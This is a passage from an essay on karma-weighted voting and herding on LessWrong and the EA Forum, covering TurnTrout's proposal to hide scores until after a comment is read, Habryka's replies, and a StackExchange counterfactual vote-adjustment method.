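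*EigenKarma*, a proposal for calculating trust across websites, would go further by giving each reader a personal set of weights. A vote would count for more if the reader trusted the voter, or trusted someone else who did. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum could also use the method. It would prevent one group from setting the weights for everybody, but readers who mostly trust people like themselves would get rankings that match their existing tastes. Newcomers might also struggle to gain influence until somebody trusted them.

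### No equal-vote recount

In 2022 the user Linch asked for a comparison of posts ranked with and without vote weights, which would be the most obvious evidence in the dispute. None seems to have been published, so nobody has shown how much the ranking would change if every user's vote counted equally.

FJehn (2021), in *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, did re-rank about 5,000 posts, but to correct for there being fewer voters in the forum's early years. FJehn divided each post's karma by the average for its month and left the vote weights in the scores. The correction was imperfect because readers can vote on old posts at any time. One commenter, AGB, recalled that one of his posts from 2015 had stayed around 10 points for most of its life, then, after the new voting system arrived, had risen to 59 over a couple of years.

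The same project shows that a recount was feasible. FJehn also measured how controversial posts were, using the number of upvotes and downvotes on each. Subtracting the downvotes from the upvotes gives an equal-vote score, even if we don't know who voted.

In 2022 Charles He gave those numbers for Arepo's post, which then had eight strong upvotes, seven normal upvotes, one strong downvote, and one normal downvote. Its equal-vote score was 13. If every voter had 1,000 karma, its weighted score would have been 54. Nearly every post would lose points if votes counted equally, so changes in how posts rank matter more than the drop in one post's score.

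Some comments' scores could even change sign. On Young's list, Lin BL gave the example of a comment with five votes and a score of 5. It might have five upvotes of 1 point, or one upvote of 9 and four downvotes of 1. With equal votes, the score would still be 5 in the first case but −3 in the second. Lin BL wanted the forum to show upvotes and downvotes separately. Sarah Cheng, who works on the forum, doubted that the benefit would justify complicating the display and slightly reducing voters' anonymity.

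Linch noted that there would be no correct ranking to compare even a full recount with. A recount could still show how much the choice between equal and karma-weighted votes affects the rankings. If the same posts came out on top, equal votes would do little for overlooked writers, and scaling votes by karma would do little to improve the selection. The differences would probably be clearest among comments in heated threads, where few people vote and strong votes are common.

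## The 2026 proposal to show scores after the comment

Besides changing vote weights, a site can limit the influence of a few early votes by changing what readers see before they vote. TurnTrout (Alex Turner), an alignment researcher who used to work at Google DeepMind, proposed this in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*. He writes on his user profile that he doesn't use LessWrong much anymore.

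LessWrong shows a comment's author, score and agreement score above its text. Readers can also attach reactions to a particular line, which appear as small icons beside it. TurnTrout objects that readers see all this before they can form their own opinion. He cites the 2013 experiment on a news site, and suspects that an agreement score of +25 sways people more than the single comment in Gwern's LessWrong test did. The icons also distract him, because he wonders who reacted, hovers to find out, and ends up thinking about those people instead of the argument. He sometimes sends readers to his own website to read his work without the icons.

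He made three main proposals:

1. Hide a comment's score and agreement score for the first hour.
2. Put the name and both scores below the text. On short comments, where the bottom is visible straight away, hide them until the comment has been on screen for a few seconds.
3. Hide the reactions until the reader reaches the end of the comment.

Readers could switch the second change on or off in their settings. TurnTrout expected the first to help most, because it would stop one lucky strong upvote from setting off a run of others.

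A little evidence suggests that an hour is long enough to matter. In the Reddit experiments, a random upvote that arrived an hour late had no detectable effect on comments, though it still raised the scores of posts. An Effective Altruism Forum user described a large subreddit that turned on Reddit's "contest mode", which hides scores and shuffles comments, for the first hour of each discussion. Before the change, the comment that finished on top appeared an average of about 4.5 minutes after the post. Afterwards, it appeared after about 11 minutes and was almost twice as long.

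So slower and longer comments apparently got a better chance. But contest mode removes the advantage of a high position as well as the visible score, and this comparison can't separate the two effects. If LessWrong hid the scores but still sorted by them, it would get only part of the benefit. Hiding scores for an hour also does little for a comment that gets only one vote in that time, since the vote will be just as conspicuous when the score appears.

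### Choosing what to read

Habryka split his reply into three comments so that people could vote on and answer each one separately. In the first, he argued that users read only a small part of what they come across, and that deciding what to read is the main thing they do on the site. He said that whether a comment is at +2 or +35 makes a huge difference to how much he wants to read it. He thought a display that prevents people from choosing what to read breaks the site's basic function, so he didn't see this as a drawback to weigh against others.

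TurnTrout answered that people could glance at the bottom of a comment and scroll up if the score was good. Habryka thought this would take too long with long comments, and that it is hard to see where a comment ends in nested threads. TurnTrout accepted this and added that people might learn to look at the bottom first, a habit he expected he would have to make an effort to avoid.

The score helps people choose what to read, which requires them to see it early, but it also sums up their independent opinions, which requires them to see it late. To separate these uses, one commenter suggested letting people vote only if they hadn't seen the scores, or giving their votes a different weight if they had. Another suggested doubling the points from people who chose to read without scores. These rules would be hard to enforce, because anyone can see the scores by opening the page in a second browser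 without logging in.

Perhaps few people would choose to read that way. After joining the site, one user tried a setting that hid such signals. They became less motivated to read anything and switched it back about a week later.

### The author's name

Habryka objected more firmly to moving the username, which he considered "maybe the most important quality signal". The username also helps readers follow a conversation. He reads a comment very differently if it comes from the post's author or from someone who has already spoken in the thread.

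A label such as "author of this post" could help readers follow the conversation without giving away the writer's reputation.

Authors' names do predict scores on LessWrong. For *Rats just wanna have fun*, DirectedEvolution (2026) spent a weekend analysing the site's posts with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Surface features of language and topic explained only a little of the variation in karma, and the author's identity explained quite a bit more. This supports Habryka on choosing what to read, but it can't separate better writing from favour towards known authors. About half of the variation remained unexplained, so readers who rely on names will still often guess a post's score wrong.

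Those figures are about posts. A comment is shorter and quicker to check, so readers probably lose less by judging it without the name.

### Rescue votes and the −5 threshold

Habryka found the hidden hour "kind of reasonable" but opposed it at first, for nearly the opposite reason to the one TurnTrout had in mind. He often sees posts and comments that have clearly annoyed somebody and received a downvote they don't seem to deserve. He gives them a strong upvote to offset it, and often removes it once other people have upvoted. He usually wouldn't strong-upvote them on their merits, so he needs to see the score to know when to do it.

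On LessWrong, upvoting a downvoted post can determine whether anyone reads it, because by default the site hides posts at −5 even from its page of all posts. One strong downvote from a user with 1,000 karma takes a newcomer's post from 1 point to −5. A normal upvote worth 2 points would bring it back to −3, but a user would have to find the hidden post to upvote it.

People cast rescue votes in response to visible scores, as they did when they upvoted downvoted comments on the news site in 2013. Hiding scores would therefore prevent some corrective votes as well as some herding. The problem would be worse if LessWrong hid scores but kept the threshold, because a post could vanish at −5 in its first hour without potential rescuers knowing it was being downvoted.

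TurnTrout replied that a good comment should have a good score by the end of the hidden period anyway, and that rescuing was rare enough to be left to a personal setting. He also warned that a downvote that seems to come from anger may be honest disagreement. Someone who is sure that a comment is right can easily believe that only a "triggered" reader would downvote it.

That warning is fair. Habryka said he wanted only to reduce the luck involved when a score is close to zero, not to cancel other people's votes. But his practice still depends a good deal on one person's judgement, and it helps only the posts that he or someone like him sees.

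A simpler remedy suggested in the same exchange was to collapse a comment only if at least two people have downvoted it, however strong their votes. No single user could then collapse a newcomer's comment alone. The protection would be weak, since one 6-point downvote and one 1-point downvote would satisfy the rule and leave the comment at −6. But it wouldn't depend on someone else rescuing the comment, and it wouldn't require hiding scores. LessWrong could also suspend the −5 rule for the first hour, although Habryka wanted poor contributions to sink and collapse almost immediately.

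### Where they moved closer

Habryka then said he had been thinking mostly of posts and quick takes (short posts that LessWrong lists on their own page), because early downvotes can deprive them of nearly all their readers. He was less worried about comments under a post and wrote that "maybe I am just sold" on hiding their early scores.

Limiting the change to comments makes sense, since people who read the comments have already opened the post, and a comment that slips a few places is still on the same page. But it leaves out the case that matters most for an author's readership, because scores would stay visible on posts, where established authors get their 9-point start.

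The two sides also arrived at similar layouts. TurnTrout came to favor a plain score at the top, to help readers choose what to read, with the voting buttons and agreement score at the bottom. A member of the site's team said they would probably choose almost the same design, but that their mock-ups had never quite worked. Repeating the score at the bottom had felt disorienting, especially for new users. The team member also wanted to keep the two kinds of vote side by side, because new users might otherwise miss that LessWrong separates approval from agreement.

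That layout would do little to reduce herding on the score itself, which readers would still see first. It would mainly discourage people from voting before they finish reading and stop the agreement score from influencing their opinion. TurnTrout considered the second benefit more important.

Visible scores affect people differently. One commenter was more motivated to look for a serious flaw in a high-scoring post because finding one there earns more status. Another put more effort into criticism when a high score meant more people were being misled.

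Nobody in the thread knew how large these effects were. One suggestion was to measure them by adding random noise to the displayed scores and checking how closely each person's votes follow the noise, which would give each person a "sheep score". Suppose someone sees 1,000 comments whose scores the site has raised and 1,000 whose scores it has lowered, and upvotes 12% of the first group and 8% of the second. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is good evidence of herding. With 100 comments in each group, the same gap could easily be luck. Individual sheep scores would be unreliable for most users, but the pooled data would amount to the large experiment that LessWrong has never had. The drawback is that the site would show readers scores that the staff know to be false.

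### What readers can already change

LessWrong's option to hide usernames addresses favouritism towards known authors but not herding, because the scores stay visible. It probably affects a small share of votes, since each user has to find it and turn it on. An older add-on called the anti-kibitzer hid both authors and scores, and GreaterWrong has a similar feature. TurnTrout published a list of browser filters that remove the scores, and another user wrote a plugin after reading his post.

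The site's newer front-page feed already puts both kinds of vote below the text, though readers still see the commenter's name first. The feed shortens comments so that readers don't have to hunt for the score under a long one.

Agreement votes, which LessWrong has had since 2022, let readers rate a comment's quality separately from whether they agree with it. Before then, a reader who found a comment useful but wrong had to choose between rewarding it and opposing it with the same vote. With two tallies, an unpopular argument can score +20 for quality and −15 for agreement. This doesn't prevent herding, because readers can see both numbers and follow the crowd on either. When the site added reactions as well, *In a world where we have reacts* asked users whether they still wanted agreement votes. One participant there worried that more icons would make users less likely to answer in complete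 sentences.

Before 2026 the team had also made some numbers less prominent. It deliberately keeps authors' total karma in the background, and on desktop it shrank the score at the top of a post and moved it to the corner.

Little seems to have changed since TurnTrout's post. *No comment* (DirectedEvolution, 2026), an essay written that November about the site's decline, still showed its score and author above the first line. The comment index on *abstractapplic's Shortform* (2024), a long-running page of quick takes, still listed each score before the username. The team doesn't seem to have announced a hidden hour for comments.

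Bear, a small blogging platform, went further in October 2026, when its creator Herman Martinus removed upvote counts altogether. According to Reece (2026), who had argued for this for years, Martinus wanted to spare authors who put sincere effort into a post from seeing a "1" beside it, right below someone else's "214". That is a different aim from making votes more accurate. Habryka's objection would still apply on LessWrong, where readers depend on the number to choose between posts.

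### Adjusting the votes afterwards

A site can also leave the display as it is and correct for herding when it ranks content. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, developed a way to do this for StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They try to estimate how people would have voted if every answer had appeared in the same circumstances.

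Their model looks at each vote in the order it arrived:

chance of an upvote = sigmoid(q + λ × R + ν × L + β ÷ (1 + D)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. R reflects how positive the earlier votes were, L is the answer's length relative to the others, and D is its position on the page, with 1 at the top. The program finds the values of λ, ν and β that best fit the voting history, along with a quality q for each answer. It then averages the predicted votes over the whole range of positions and earlier votes, so that no answer benefits from having had a good position or favorable earlier votes.

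Votes that go with the crowd count for less because the model already expects them. Each vote pushes the estimate of q by an amount proportional to

v − p,

where v is 1 for an upvote and 0 for a downvote, and p is the chance of an upvote that the model had predicted. Suppose an answer is at the top with a very positive record, so that p is 0.82. Another upvote pushes its quality up by only 0.18 units, while a downvote pushes it down by 0.82. In neutral circumstances, where p is 0.5, either vote moves it by 0.5.

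Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two made-up answers in the same position. Both get three upvotes and three downvotes, for a score of zero. Answer A gets all its upvotes first, while B's votes alternate. The method rates A at −0.146 and B at −0.118, because A's later upvotes followed a majority and its first downvotes went against one. Both ratings are negative, probably because the method ignores the first vote on each answer, which leaves two upvotes and three downvotes.

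The gap between those ratings is tiny. With everything else at zero, they give A a 46.4% chance of an upvote and B a 47.1% chance. Position makes a similarly small difference in another example, where two answers get three upvotes each. The answer in second place ends up at 0.486 and the one in first place at 0.466. The method is designed to keep its estimates close to zero when there are so few votes.

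### How well the adjustment works

The first test used simulated votes on answers whose quality the researchers had set. On all eight boards they examined in detail, the adjusted ranking was closer to the true ranking than the plain score was. But they generated the votes with the same formula the method uses, so the method was almost bound to do well.

Nobody knows the true quality of real answers, so the researchers substituted two measures produced by the AI model GPT-4o: the tone of the comments under an answer, and a rating of how helpful the answer was. They compared their method with one from 2016 that corrects for herding but not for position. Their correlations can be roughly converted into the share of answer pairs that each ranking puts in the same order as the helpfulness ratings, where guessing would get 50%.

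| StackExchange board | Plain score | 2016 method | Counterfactual adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 54% | 61% | 63% |
| Ask Ubuntu | 53% | 56% | 59% |
| MathOverflow | 55% | 51% | 57% |
| Philosophy | 57% | 58% | 58% |
| Code Golf Meta | 59% | 58% | 58% |

The adjustment beat both alternatives on 74 to 78% of the 120 largest boards, depending on the measure. Liu and colleagues write that it had the highest rank correlation with comment tone on all eight boards, but their results show the plain score ahead on Code Golf Meta, at 0.166 against 0.107 for the adjustment.

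The proxies for quality are also doubtful. People who comment on an answer can see its score, so their comments may partly reflect the same herding. The helpfulness rating depends partly on those comments, because the researchers told GPT-4o to consider them. A test with human experts who saw neither votes nor comments would be much more convincing.

A more basic problem is telling herding from merit. If ten people in a row upvote an answer, they may be following one another or may all have noticed that it is right. Liu and colleagues assume that only features such as length affect both an answer's earlier votes and its next one, but quality plainly does too. The separate q for each answer should absorb some of quality's effect, but the method could still discount votes that a good answer had earned.

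The same confusion may affect their comparison of communities, which found high conformity on mathematics boards and low conformity on politics and philosophy boards. They measured conformity by how much more likely people are to vote with the majority than against it, and mathematicians may vote together simply because they can check a proof.

### Using it on LessWrong

LessWrong's staff have the necessary voting records. Comments would be easier to start with. The site sorts them by score by default, so the staff could work out roughly where each one appeared on the page when somebody voted on it. For posts, they would also need to know what each reader's front page looked like, and half of that now comes from a recommendation service. The formula treats every vote as a plain yes or no, so it would also have to account for strong votes.

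The gains might be small, because most LessWrong comments get few votes. Of the eight StackExchange boards, Philosophy had the fewest votes per answer, about 6.5, and the adjustment barely improved its ranking. Politics had about 17, and its ranking improved much more. A method that learns from the order of votes needs enough votes to learn from, but two boards can't establish that more votes lead to larger gains.

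Liu and colleagues suggest that others could add the author's reputation to the model, but that would be harder than adding position. The method can separate the effect of an answer's position from its quality because the position changes from one vote to the next. The author stays the same for every vote, so a post that does well because of a famous name looks the same as one that does well because it is good. The records would have to include some voters who couldn't see the name. People who have chosen to hide usernames could provide a few, though they probably differ from other voters in other ways too.
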